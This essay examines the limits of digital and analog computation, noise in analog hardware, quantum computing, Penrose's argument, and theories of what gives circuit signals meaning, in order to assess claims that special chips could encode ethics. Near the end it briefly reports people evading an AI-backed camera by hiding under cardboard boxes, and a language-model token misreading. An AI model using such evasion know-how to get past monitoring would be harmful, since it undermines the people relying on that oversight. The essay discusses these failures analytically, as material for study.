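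On a Turing machine, this condition applies to approximations of the input. The number 1/3 might be given as 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 or as 0.4, 0.34, 0.334, and so on. A transparent program must reach the same result from both sequences, because both represent the same number. Boche and colleagues show that a correct and transparent program for a function exists exactly when the machine can compute that function. The general imaging problem therefore has a transparent solver on a BSS machine but not on a Turing machine. They conclude that trustworthy AI may depend on the computing model, and that a partial shift to analog techniques "seems inevitable", for reasons of trust as well as energy.

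Researchers use this argument today. In a public lecture, *Reliable and Sustainable AI*, Kutyniok (2025) cited the computability limits of digital hardware and then presented brain-inspired analog hardware as a route to "provably reliable" AI. In *The Shared Prosperity Internet*, a plan for future networks co-authored by Boche, Cabrera, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether BSS machines could handle tasks that digital ones cannot. They postulate that analog designs could surpass digital ones on some measures of trust and list noise as an unsolved challenge.

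### Deciding whether a number is zero

A much simpler problem, deciding whether a number *x* is zero, separates the two kinds of machine in the same way. Suppose a program receives *x* as a sequence of approximations, the *n*th accurate to within 1/2<sup>n</sup>. The program may read as many of them as it needs, but it must eventually answer "zero" or "not zero".

If *x* is not zero, the program can detect this. For example, when *x* = 0.001, the eleventh approximation is accurate to within 1/2048, or about 0.0005. The approximation must therefore be larger than its maximum error, so the program can safely output "not zero".

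The difficulty arises when *x* is zero. Suppose a program always answers correctly and receives the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on. It must eventually stop and answer "zero", having read only a finite number *n* of approximations. But the same *n* zeros are also acceptable approximations to 1/2<sup>n</sup>, because each is within its permitted error. If *x* is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, the program can therefore read the same zeros and give the same answer, which is now wrong. So no program always answers correctly.

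The proof doesn't depend on bits, so a ternary computer or a person with a pencil would fail for the same reason. A BSS machine succeeds because it holds the exact value of *x* and compares it with zero in one step. If it instead received *x* as a sequence of approximations, it would be in the same position as the digital program after *n* zeros.

A real analog circuit has the same limitation. A comparator, a component that detects which of two voltages is higher, cannot reliably distinguish an input of zero from an input of 0.001 millivolts if the input carries 0.1 millivolts of random noise. An engineer can average many readings to reduce the noise, but this produces a series of increasingly accurate approximations, which the digital program already had.

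In practice, engineers allow some tolerance. A program can always answer either "below 0.002" or "at least 0.001" if both answers are acceptable for numbers in between. It needs only one approximation accurate to within 0.0005, which it compares with 0.0015. The two thermostats work this way too, since the furnace may be on or off between 19 and 21 degrees. But for numbers between 0.001 and 0.002, the answer can depend on which approximation the program receives, so this sensible program is not transparent in the formal sense. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would need adjusting for methods that accept any answer close enough to a correct one.

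### Why the imaging problem contains a zero test

Imagine a picture with only two pixels, of brightness *u* and *v*, and a scanner that makes one measurement:

*u* + (1 + *t*)*v* = 1.

The small number *t* describes how much more sensitive the scanner is to the second pixel than to the first. Basis pursuit, with its tolerance set to zero for simplicity, picks the solution with the smallest total brightness. If *t* is above zero, the second pixel needs less brightness to produce the same measurement, so the solution puts all the brightness there, giving *u* = 0 and *v* = 1/(1 + *t*). If *t* is below zero, the solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. When *t* crosses zero, the bright spot jumps from one pixel to the other. A program that receives only approximations to *t* may have to choose a pixel before those approximations determine whether *t* is above or below zero.

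Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove a general version of this in *Computability of Optimizers*. Under some technical conditions, if the solutions on the two sides of a boundary always stay at least a distance κ apart, no computable function comes within κ/2 of the correct solution everywhere. In the two-pixel example, the distance is about 1.41, so no program can guarantee an error below about 0.71. A program that ignored the scanner and always assigned half the brightness to each pixel would do about as well.

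An exact machine would always solve the mathematical problem correctly, but its solution may not be the true picture. Suppose the true picture has all its light in the first pixel and *t* is 0.000001. The measurement is 1, and exact basis pursuit puts the light in the second pixel, because that lowers the total brightness by a millionth. Exact arithmetic cannot prevent this error, because the single measurement hardly distinguishes the two pixels.

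This example is deliberately fragile, but Boche and colleagues point out that their result also holds for sets of well-conditioned problems, which pass the usual checks for sensitivity to small errors. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) shows how much accuracy can be lost. For any whole number *K* above 2, it constructs a class of problems for which no algorithm can guarantee *K* correct digits. An algorithm can guarantee *K* − 1 digits but may take arbitrarily long, while *K* − 2 digits can be computed quickly. The paper also shows that standard software can fail on basic problems drawn at random from ordinary distributions.

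They explain that medical imaging works anyway because many problems in the sciences satisfy the robust nullspace property, which roughly ensures that the measurements can tell simple pictures apart. For those problems, a digital computer can quickly find the basis pursuit solution down to an error of about δ, where δ is the tolerance allowed for measurement noise. The barrier begins somewhere between half of δ and a small multiple of it. The standard guarantees for recovering the true picture allow errors of about the same size, so the noisy measurements could not have justified most of the digits that the computer cannot deliver.

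### Exact machines need exact data

The strongest reason to doubt the practical advantage of BSS machines is that they lose it when their inputs are approximate. Bastounis and colleagues prove their barrier for both Turing and BSS machines when both receive approximate inputs. Boche and colleagues accept this result, but reply that it neglects the core strength of a BSS machine, processing real numbers without error, and that they wanted to know what the machine can do when it does so.

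That is a legitimate mathematical question, but a safety proposal has to consider the data a machine will actually receive. A scanner, camera or microphone has limited accuracy, whatever computer it is connected to. The mathematician Steve Smale, one of three people the BSS machine is named after, wrote that algorithms working only in exact arithmetic "can offer only limited understanding", and called for models with approximate inputs and rounding.

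A digital computer can test whether a number stored exactly in its memory is zero. If *t* is given in the two-pixel problem as a finite decimal, a digital program can solve the problem exactly. The program cannot determine whether that decimal equals the scanner's true sensitivity, but neither could a BSS machine connected to the same sensor.

Neither the BSS model nor the Turing model is simply more powerful than the other. A BSS machine works by arithmetic and comparison, so it cannot compute square roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions in general, while a Turing machine can compute them to any accuracy. Boche and colleagues ran into this limit with the square-root lasso, a close relative of basis pursuit. The quantity to be minimised includes a square root, and they could not establish a solution on a BSS machine without changing the problem or adding a special square-root module.

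The paper also lists other limits. The algorithm that solves basis pursuit on a BSS machine may take impractically long. For problems in complex numbers, the two models share some barriers. The approximate version that a BSS machine can solve has no bound on how far its answer might be from the original one. It is unclear whether anyone could build a BSS machine, partly because random noise complicates or prevents exact processing, and there is no agreed mathematical model of analog computing in general.

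### How precise a voltage can be

Suppose a circuit represents numbers by voltages between 0 and 1 volt, and random noise shifts each voltage by about 0.1 millivolts. The circuit can then distinguish roughly 10,000 values, so each voltage carries about 13 bits (log<sub>2</sub>(10,000) ≈ 13.3). A single-precision number in a digital computer has 24 significant bits. To match it, the analog circuit would have to distinguish steps of 1/2<sup>24</sup> volts, or about 60 nanovolts.

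Heat alone makes this difficult because it moves charge in a circuit randomly. The resulting noise on a capacitor, a component that stores charge, is √(*kT*/*C*) volts, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *C* is the capacitance. For a 1-picofarad capacitor at room temperature, the noise is about 64 microvolts, roughly a thousand times the 60-nanovolt step. The table gives the capacitance at which thermal noise equals one step.

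| Bits over a 1-volt range | Size of one step | Capacitance needed at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 millivolts | 0.0003 picofarads |
| 14 | 61 microvolts | 1.1 picofarads |
| 24 | 60 nanovolts | 1.2 microfarads |
| 53 | 0.0000000001 microvolts | about 340 billion farads |

Each additional bit requires four times the capacitance, or four times as many readings to average. Going from 13 bits to 24 by averaging would take about four million readings. In a digital machine, an additional bit requires one more memory cell. Charge also comes in whole electrons, which limits precision further. One electron changes the voltage on a 1-picofarad capacitor by about 160 nanovolts, so a 60-nanovolt step would be less than half an electron.

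The last row of the table corresponds to an ordinary double-precision number, and a BSS machine needs infinitely many digits. Actual analog AI hardware uses much lower precision than either. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a survey by Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, reports that a typical memory device stores about 4 bits and that 4 to 8 bits are enough for the converters that read out the results. Designers who need more precision spread a number over several devices, each holding a few of its bits, much as a digital machine uses several digits.

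Analog hardware can be useful despite its low precision. Semenova and Porte (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, treat the signal-to-noise ratio at a network's output as the upper limit on its accuracy, and find that analog networks can be surprisingly robust. A network that works well despite noise cannot be relying on the digits that the noise destroys. A digital emulation can therefore reproduce everything the network uses by keeping a few more digits than the noise leaves intact and adding random noise of the same kind.

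### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

The idea that analog networks might exceed digital computers goes back to work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in the 1990s. They studied recurrent neural networks, in which outputs feed back in as inputs, and showed that the power of such a network depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Networks whose weights are fractions can do what Turing machines do. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) reports that networks with whole-number weights are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, and that networks with arbitrary real weights can have "super-Turing" abilities.

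The additional power comes from information stored in the digits of a weight. All computer programs can be put in a numbered list. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program on the list, whether it eventually stops. But there is a real number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it runs forever. A network with this number as a weight could read the first digit by checking whether the number is at least one half, then remove that digit, double what remains, and repeat.

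Doubling the number also doubles any error in it. If the weight is a voltage between 0 and 1 with an error of 0.1 millivolts, the error exceeds half a volt after thirteen doublings. Later digits are meaningless, so the network could report on only about thirteen programs. Setting the weight is just as much of a problem, because the manufacturer would already need to know the answers. A digital computer that trained the network could not find the weight either, since it can produce only computable numbers.

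In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of analog noise reduces a broad class of analog machines to finite automata. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that analog networks with Gaussian noise, in which very large disturbances are rare but possible, cannot even do everything that finite automata can. For example, such a network cannot reliably remember whether the first symbol of an arbitrarily long message was a 1, because a large disturbance will eventually corrupt its memory.

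These theorems do not show that analog machines are much worse than digital ones. Every real digital computer has limited memory, so it too is a finite automaton, although one with an enormous number of states. Digital circuits also suffer from noise, but they cope with it better because each element pushes its voltage back towards the nearest permitted level before errors build up. Grouping voltages into separate symbols discards fine detail but lets the remaining information last through billions of steps.

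### Shannon's analog computer

In 1941, Claude Shannon gave a mathematical description of the differential analyser, a machine that solved equations with rotating shafts and discs. His general purpose analog computer consists of units that add, multiply, supply constants and integrate (accumulate a quantity over time). Connecting the units amounts to writing differential equations of the form *y*′ = *p*(*y*), where *p* is built from polynomials.

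*Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly, 2016) explains that, on a bounded interval, Shannon's machine can compute exactly those functions that a Turing machine can, provided it may take as long as it needs and improve its answer as it goes. Digital programs are allowed to do this, but Shannon required his machine to output the value for time *t* exactly at time *t*. Under that requirement it could not produce the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, so for many years it seemed weaker than a digital computer. Without the requirement, it can compute the gamma function too.

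A small example illustrates the equivalence. An integrator with its output fed back to its input can make a voltage decay from 1 volt according to *x*′ = −*x*. After one unit of time, the exact value is about 0.36788 volts. A digital program can imitate the decay by repeatedly subtracting a small fraction of the current value. With 100 steps, it gets 0.36603, an error of almost 2 millivolts. With 10,000 steps, the error is about 0.018 millivolts, well below the 0.1 millivolts of noise in the earlier circuit.

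Turing answered the general objection in 1950. Critics argued that a machine with discrete states could not imitate the nervous system, because the nervous system is continuous and a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. Turing agreed that a digital computer could not predict exactly what a differential analyser would answer. But if asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell which machine had replied. Turing's argument is good because a second differential analyser would not reproduce the first one's exact errors either, so the emulation only has to match the pattern of likely answers.

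Analog machines might still be faster. Comparing running times directly is misleading, because rescaling time speeds up a differential equation on paper. In *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016), Bournez, Graça and Pouly instead measure effort by the length of the curve that the solution traces. By this measure, the equations can solve with curves of polynomial length exactly the problems that a digital computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes a 1986 analysis by Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson, who required every analog machine to have a limited absolute precision, since temperature changes and even the moon's gravity disturb real devices. They argued that if a problem takes a digital computer exponential time, an analog machine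 that solves it would need exponential resources of some kind.

None of this shows that hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond any Turing machine, is impossible in every conceivable universe. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jack Copeland's view that machines in some possible world could exceed Turing machines, which leaves open whether any could in ours. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats whether hypercomputation is possible as a separate question for each physical theory, with potentially different answers. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) finds that no one has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable. It also distinguishes running a process from predicting its outcome, which people easily confuse. A computer can carry out every step of a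 process even when no general method can answer every question about where the process will end.

Testing alone cannot prove that a device computes something no Turing machine can, because a digital program could produce any finite list of correct answers by looking them up in a table. A developer who claimed to have built such a hypercomputer would also need a well-supported physical theory that explains how the device exceeds Turing machines and accounts for noise.

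### Using the theorems in a safety proposal

A safety proposal can reasonably cite the digital barrier as a reason to distrust sweeping guarantees. No company can deliver software that solves every imaging problem of a certain size to any accuracy. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably detect all the cases in which a given algorithm fails, so the software can't always warn its users. The remedy is to state which problems a system covers and how large its errors can be. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that algorithms can still compute accurate and stable networks for some useful tasks, such as Fourier imaging from sparse data.

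Boche and colleagues prove that a Turing machine can compute the output of a trained network, provided that its basic functions are computable, as the standard ones are. Their work therefore does not show that digital chips corrupt the behaviour of neural networks in general. The barrier concerns finding a network that solves every problem in a broad class. The result also concerns problems with a known correct answer, since the table *A* and the rule for choosing a picture are given in advance. In most decisions with moral weight, people have incomplete information and may disagree about what counts as correct. Boche and colleagues say that such cases may not fit their framework.

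A network can be "transparent" in this formal sense without being understandable or fair. Suppose a network rejects loan applications from certain postcodes. It meets the formal condition if its output depends only on the application and not on how the machine represents the numbers. An applicant would still not know why the bank refused, and the rule would still be unfair. Boche and colleagues describe their condition as a minimum requirement and say that the opaque workings of a neural network call for further analysis. Moving the network to a BSS machine would not provide that analysis or change which applications it rejects.

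A proposal that recommends analog chips because of these theorems must therefore show that the chip keeps the BSS machine's advantage despite noise and approximate data. It must also connect accuracy in solving equations to the promised safety property. Arguments that analog chips save energy don't depend on either point and may well be right.

### Quantum computers

Unlike analog computers, quantum computers appear to be much faster than any ordinary machine at certain tasks. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing *n* qubits generally takes 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, which is about a quadrillion for 50 qubits. An ordinary computer can still calculate what the qubits will do, given enough time and memory.

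Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Reliable AI*, conclude that a function is computable on a quantum Turing machine exactly when it is computable on a classical one. The barrier for inverse problems therefore applies to both. This usefully corrects the earlier paper by Lee and colleagues, which mentioned quantum computers, along with BSS machines, as possible ways past the limits of digital hardware.

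Quantum computers change how long some problems take to solve. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers far faster than any known classical method, which threatens much of today's encryption. Grover's algorithm searches an unsorted collection in a number of steps that grows with the square root of its size, so a million entries take on the order of a thousand steps. Bacho and colleagues stress that many problems gain little or nothing. These speedups can support a safety proposal's claim that a quantum computer would break a certain code or finish a certain check in time, but not a claim that qubits let a system represent moral considerations that ordinary bits cannot, because an ordinary computer can emulate the qubits, however slowly.

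### Penrose's argument that minds exceed computation

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. If he is right, a computer that only follows rules might never understand what people value, however well its makers train it.

The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any program that prints statements of arithmetic and never prints a false one, Gödel's method yields a statement that is true exactly if the program never prints it. If the program printed this statement, the statement would be false. The program therefore never prints it, and the statement is true. A mathematician who follows this reasoning knows a truth that the program will never print. Penrose concludes that no program can capture everything mathematicians can understand.

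The conclusion depends on the mathematician knowing that the program prints no falsehoods. That may be easy to check for a short program, but nobody could be sure of it for a program as complicated as a human brain, so mathematicians' thinking could still follow a program whose reliability they cannot establish. A computer can also prove the part of the argument that does not depend on this knowledge, which is that the statement is true if the program prints only truths. Turing considered an earlier version of the argument in 1950 and replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once.

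Many arguments from substrate don't specify what an emulation of the brain would lack, but Penrose proposed that it would lack a non-computable physical process. Penrose does not think that the known laws of physics provide such a process, and assigned it to a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity. Penrose also suggested that it operates in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Engineers design both analog and digital chips using known physics, so even someone who accepts the whole argument has no reason to expect more understanding from an analog chip than from a digital one.

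## What gives a physical signal its meaning?

For a chip to "encode" ethics, its signals would have to be about right and wrong, so that one meant "this would hurt someone" and another meant "this is safe". Having enough voltage levels and enough precision would not be sufficient. A complete record of a chip's voltages does not specify what its signals mean, and in some cases it doesn't even determine which logical function the chip computes.

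### One circuit, two logic gates

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, the philosopher Shagrir describes a circuit with two inputs and one output. It works with three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case.

To treat this as an ordinary logic gate, an engineer has to assign each of the three ranges to 0 or 1. Low counts as 0 and high as 1, but the middle range could go with either. The last two columns below show each row under the two groupings.

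| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
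| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Without the repeated rows, the two groupings give two familiar truth tables.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Middle counts as 0: AND | Middle counts as 1: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is simultaneously an AND gate under one grouping and an OR gate under the other. Keeping the three ranges separate gives a third function. If low means "false", middle "unknown" and high "true", the circuit outputs its inputs' value when they are the same and "unknown" when they differ. This matches neither of Kleene's tables, because both give "false" for "true and false".

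The same thing can happen in larger machines. Shagrir pairs this circuit with a second three-range circuit. Under one grouping, the pair adds two binary digits, so inputs of 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for two. Under the other grouping, the pair is two OR gates, so the same inputs give 11.

Even a circuit with only two voltage ranges can be read as computing different functions, which Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) call computational indeterminacy in *The indeterminacy of computation*. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high counts as 1, and an OR gate if low counts as 1. The choice makes no difference only if the function stays the same when every 0 and 1 is swapped in its inputs and outputs. This is true of negation, but of only one in 65,536 functions of five binary inputs. Analog devices can be ambiguous too. A box that receives 2 volts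 and 3 volts and outputs 5 volts has added 2 and 3 if the voltages stand for their own values, but it has multiplied 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000 if they stand for base-ten logarithms.

The physical facts rule out most logical functions, though they can leave more than one. For example, no consistent grouping makes Shagrir's circuit an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The only grouping left to try counts middle as 1 and both low and high as 0. Two low inputs then give 0, but a low and a high input give 1. Both pairs count as 0 and 0, so this grouping gives two outputs for the same inputs, which no logical function can do.

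### What decides between AND and OR

Suppose the circuit controls a valve in a chemical plant. Two safety checks each send the circuit a high voltage to approve opening the valve, or a low voltage to refuse. The valve's motor starts only when the circuit's output exceeds 6.5 volts, which requires both checks to approve. A technician later fits a motor that starts at 3.5 volts, so the valve now opens if at least one check approves. The safeguard is much weaker, although the circuit has not changed.

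Shagrir argues that which function a circuit computes depends at least partly on what its voltages represent. A circuit can carry out several functions at once, and the one that matters depends on its task. The voltages alone cannot determine which one that is, because they are the same in every case. Shagrir proposes grouping voltages by what they represent. If low and middle voltages both represent "not approved" and only high represents "approved", the circuit is an AND gate. A change in content changes the computation only if it changes the grouping. Suppose low and middle represent green things and high represents red things. If low and middle come to represent apples instead, and high represents oranges, the grouping is the same and so is the computation. If the middle range then switches from apples to oranges, the computation changes.

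In Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a similar gate connects two touch sensors to a robot arm. In one set-up, touch produces a high voltage and the arm moves if either sensor is touched, so an engineer would explain the movement by the OR function. In the other, touch produces a low voltage and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched, so the engineer would use AND. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan denies that content is needed to explain the difference. The sensors send different voltages in the two set-ups, and the gate's causal organisation determines how it responds to them. Once we specify its response to each voltage, Egan sees nothing indeterminate left for content to resolve. Egan calls the statement that a voltage represents pressure a "gloss", a useful description that does not explain the behaviour or determine which computation the gate performs.

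Egan's reply seems right about what moves the arm and the valve. A plant inspector can use the voltages and the motor's threshold to predict when the valve will open, without asking what anything means. But the inspector may also want to know whether this plant's safeguard does the same job as one made of water pipes. To answer that, the inspector needs a way to group physical states, and Shagrir asks what makes one grouping the right one.

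Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, accepts that the voltages do not determine whether a gate is AND or OR, but denies that a computation has to be either. Dewhurst argues that the physical pattern of input and output voltages is enough to distinguish one computing mechanism from another. The drawback is that a three-range adder and a two-range adder count as different computations, even though people can use both for the same sums. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, the view might imply that no two machines compute the same thing. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, which they find implausible.

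Fresco and colleagues review these options and accept the indeterminacy. There may be no fact about which of several functions a part computes when it is considered alone, and they suggest that brains could exploit this by using one structure for several tasks. A scientist who claims that a part computes one particular function therefore needs more evidence, usually from the parts around it. Their main example is a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. The neuron adds its inputs, which amounts to multiplying the original quantities if the inputs are logarithms, so researchers have to look upstream to find out whether they are.

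These positions have different consequences for the claim that a chip encodes ethics. If Shagrir is right, anyone making the claim has to establish what the chip's signals represent before saying what it computes, and so cannot cite the computation as the source of the moral content. On Dewhurst's view, the chip has a definite computational structure, but that structure is a pattern of voltages with no ethical content. Egan could accept "this voltage means refuse" as a helpful gloss on the chip's wiring. Fresco and colleagues would want the neighbouring components examined.

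A reviewer doesn't have to choose among the four views, because on all of them the chip's voltages alone don't give it moral content. In Ternary Moral Logic, for example, the 0.55-volt signal produces a pause only if the next component is built to wait at that level. A component built to act on anything above 0.4 volts would proceed on the same signal.

### What fixes content

If voltages don't determine what a signal is about, philosophers have mainly proposed that its causal links to the world, a function it acquired through selection or training, or its role in reasoning does. For example, suppose a network was trained to flag harmful requests, and many of the harmful examples in its training data contained swear words. Researchers find an internal state that becomes strongly active when the network flags a request, and they want to know whether it represents harm or only swearing.

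On a simple causal account, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The researchers would vary the requests and record what activates the state. If it responds to a harmless joke full of swearing but not to a polite request for help with a poisoning, it represents swearing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that causation alone is not enough. Suppose a fox at dusk activates someone's "dog" state. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or fox at dusk", and the person has not made a mistake. An account of content should allow for mistakes, especially if people want to use it to judge a safety system.

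Language models raise a further difficulty for causal accounts, because many of them learn about the world only through text. Paris affects such a model only through people who saw the city, or read about it, and then wrote something. The text still carries some information about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that Llama-2 language models have internal representations of space and time with a simple linear structure. But the models acquired these representations by predicting text, without acting in the world or inquiring into what is true, and some theories hold that meaning requires one or the other.

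Teleosemantic theories, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, explain meaning in terms of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, so a dog detector's response to a fox is an error. For a network, training would have to take the place of natural selection. The researchers would look at the training data and ask what the state did that caused training to strengthen it. If people had labelled the examples by judging harm, the state might have the function of detecting harm, and its response to the joke would be an error. But if every harmful example contained swearing and no harmless one did, a swearing detector would have done just as well in training, and the training history would not show which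 function the state had.

Function-based theories also have trouble with things that lack a history. An exact duplicate of a person that came together by chance would have the same internal organisation as the person, but no process would have selected its states for anything, so a strict theory implies that they represent nothing. Language models did not evolve either, but they were trained, and whether their states represent anything under such a theory depends largely on whether training is the right kind of history.

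According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning depends on its role in reasoning. Part of having the concept "dog" is being able to infer that a dog is an animal. To apply this theory, the researchers would artificially activate the network's internal state and observe what followed. The state would play the role of a concept of harm if the network began to predict injuries and suggest safer alternatives, but not if it only asked people to use more polite language.

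*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this kind of argument even for the word "and". People grasp "and" partly through rules such as inferring A from "A and B". The paper argues that a language model may follow the same rules, but that its "and" expresses conjunction only if A and B already express propositions. It denies that a model's outputs express any. A footnote acknowledges that some role theorists state the rules in terms of the form of sentences alone. The objection has less force against their version, because A and B then only have to be well-formed sentences, which a model can produce.

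So the accounts can disagree about the same network. But none of them depends on how many voltage levels its chip has, because the causal links, the training history and the pattern of inferences could all be the same on binary and ternary hardware. An engineer can test the network on polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones to help find out whether it will work, without choosing an account.

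### Is computation only in the eye of the observer?

Circuits don't carry labels for what their signals mean. From this, some people conclude that a computer computes only because people interpret it that way. They argue that it therefore has no meanings or goals of its own, and that fears about what an AI might pursue are confused. John Searle and Hilary Putnam made the best-known arguments that computation depends on interpretation.

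Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person's answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for meaning. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* turns to computation itself and argues that physics describes masses, charges and voltages, but contains no 0s and 1s until somebody assigns them. Searle combined the two arguments in The New York Review of Books, writing that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax and "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Searle also wrote that just about anything can be a digital computer.

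Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. In a simplified version of the argument, a thermostat's furnace is off, on, on and off over four minutes. Over the same four minutes, a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If we define "off" as the rock's first or fourth state and "on" as its second or third, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the thermostat.

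Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that Putnam exposed a gap in the theory of implementation but argues that his conclusion fails. As with Searle's wall, Chalmers objects that the rock would have to respond correctly to inputs it never received. If the room had been warm in the second minute, the thermostat would have left the furnace off, but nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Petroncini, in the LessWrong post *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, argues more simply that the rule that turns a processor's voltages into bits is fixed before any program runs and stays the same for all programs, whereas the rule for the rock is written afterwards by someone who already knows what the thermostat did. Nobody could use the rock to run a furnace, because they would need a working thermostat to interpret it.

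*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does during one run. Bishop argues against Chalmers that what a system would have done with other inputs cannot matter. This may be a serious argument about minds, but it is little use for dismissing risk, because an operator deciding whether to trust a machine needs to know what it would do if somebody pressed the stop button, even if nobody ever does.

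*From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, uses an AND/OR circuit as evidence that computation depends on an observer. It also connects the circuit with Lerchner's claim that symbolic computation is an abstraction imposed by a "mapmaker". Shagrir's AND/OR circuit shows that people can describe one device in more than one way, but it doesn't support the claim that anything computes everything. Shagrir explicitly contrasts the circuit with Putnam's rock. The rock requires an arbitrary collection of physical states for each symbol, while the circuit's groupings use one physical property, voltage, in the way engineers normally do.

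*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies to the mapmaker objection by separating labels from causal structure. People choose the labels, but they can test which earlier states affect later ones. With the original motor, the valve opens only when both checks pass, whether the engineer writes AND or OR on the diagram.

Meaning can depend on people in different ways. Shagrir notes that the contents of a laptop's states may come from its designers and users without depending on any passing observer. Similarly, a bank balance exists only because of human practices, but a customer can't change it by reading the statement differently.

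Even if Searle is right that no computer has meanings of its own, the conclusion about goals doesn't follow, because a machine can steer towards an outcome without such meanings. A chess program may attach no meaning to the word "queen", but it will still take an opponent's queen when that helps it win, and its lack of understanding doesn't make it easier to beat.

### The claim that computers can't do mathematics

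*Computers Can't Do Math* (2024), an essay in Plough, accepts that machines might outperform people at many cognitive tasks but maintains that no computer can do mathematics. Its main argument comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a pupil passes every test of single-digit addition and then insists that 40 plus 40 is 67. The pupil seems never to have been adding, only doing something that gave the same results for small numbers. The essay argues that all machines are like this pupil, because they produce the right answers within a certain range and people agree to treat them as if they were adding. It quotes the philosopher James Ross, who wrote that a machine "adds the way puppets walk".

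This is another form of indeterminacy, because any finite list of answers fits many different rules. But Kripke raised the puzzle about people, whose past answers are also finite in number. The essayist replies that if human minds were in the same position as computers, mathematics would be "basically fake", so people must do something different, although nobody knows how they do it. This claim about understanding could be true, and no amount of success by a machine would refute it.

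The essay also claims, against the evidence, that people could defeat a dangerous AI by exploiting states of the world that are invisible to it. The 32-bit float, a common number format, cannot store 16,777,217. The essayist infers that every digital computer has integers it "does not and cannot know about", and that some states of the world must therefore be invisible to any AI. But 25 ordinary bits store 16,777,217 exactly, and larger numbers only need more memory. A program can also reason about a number without storing its digits, for example by proving in a few symbols that 2 multiplied by itself a trillion times, plus 1, is odd.

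AI systems do have blind spots. The essay describes US Marines who hid under cardboard boxes to walk past an AI-backed camera, and a Pokémon-related word that an older version of ChatGPT read as "distribute". These failures are worth studying, but missing integers don't cause them, and the essayist concedes that the ChatGPT error probably had a much higher-level cause. Every system has some blind spot, but people may not find the right one in time.

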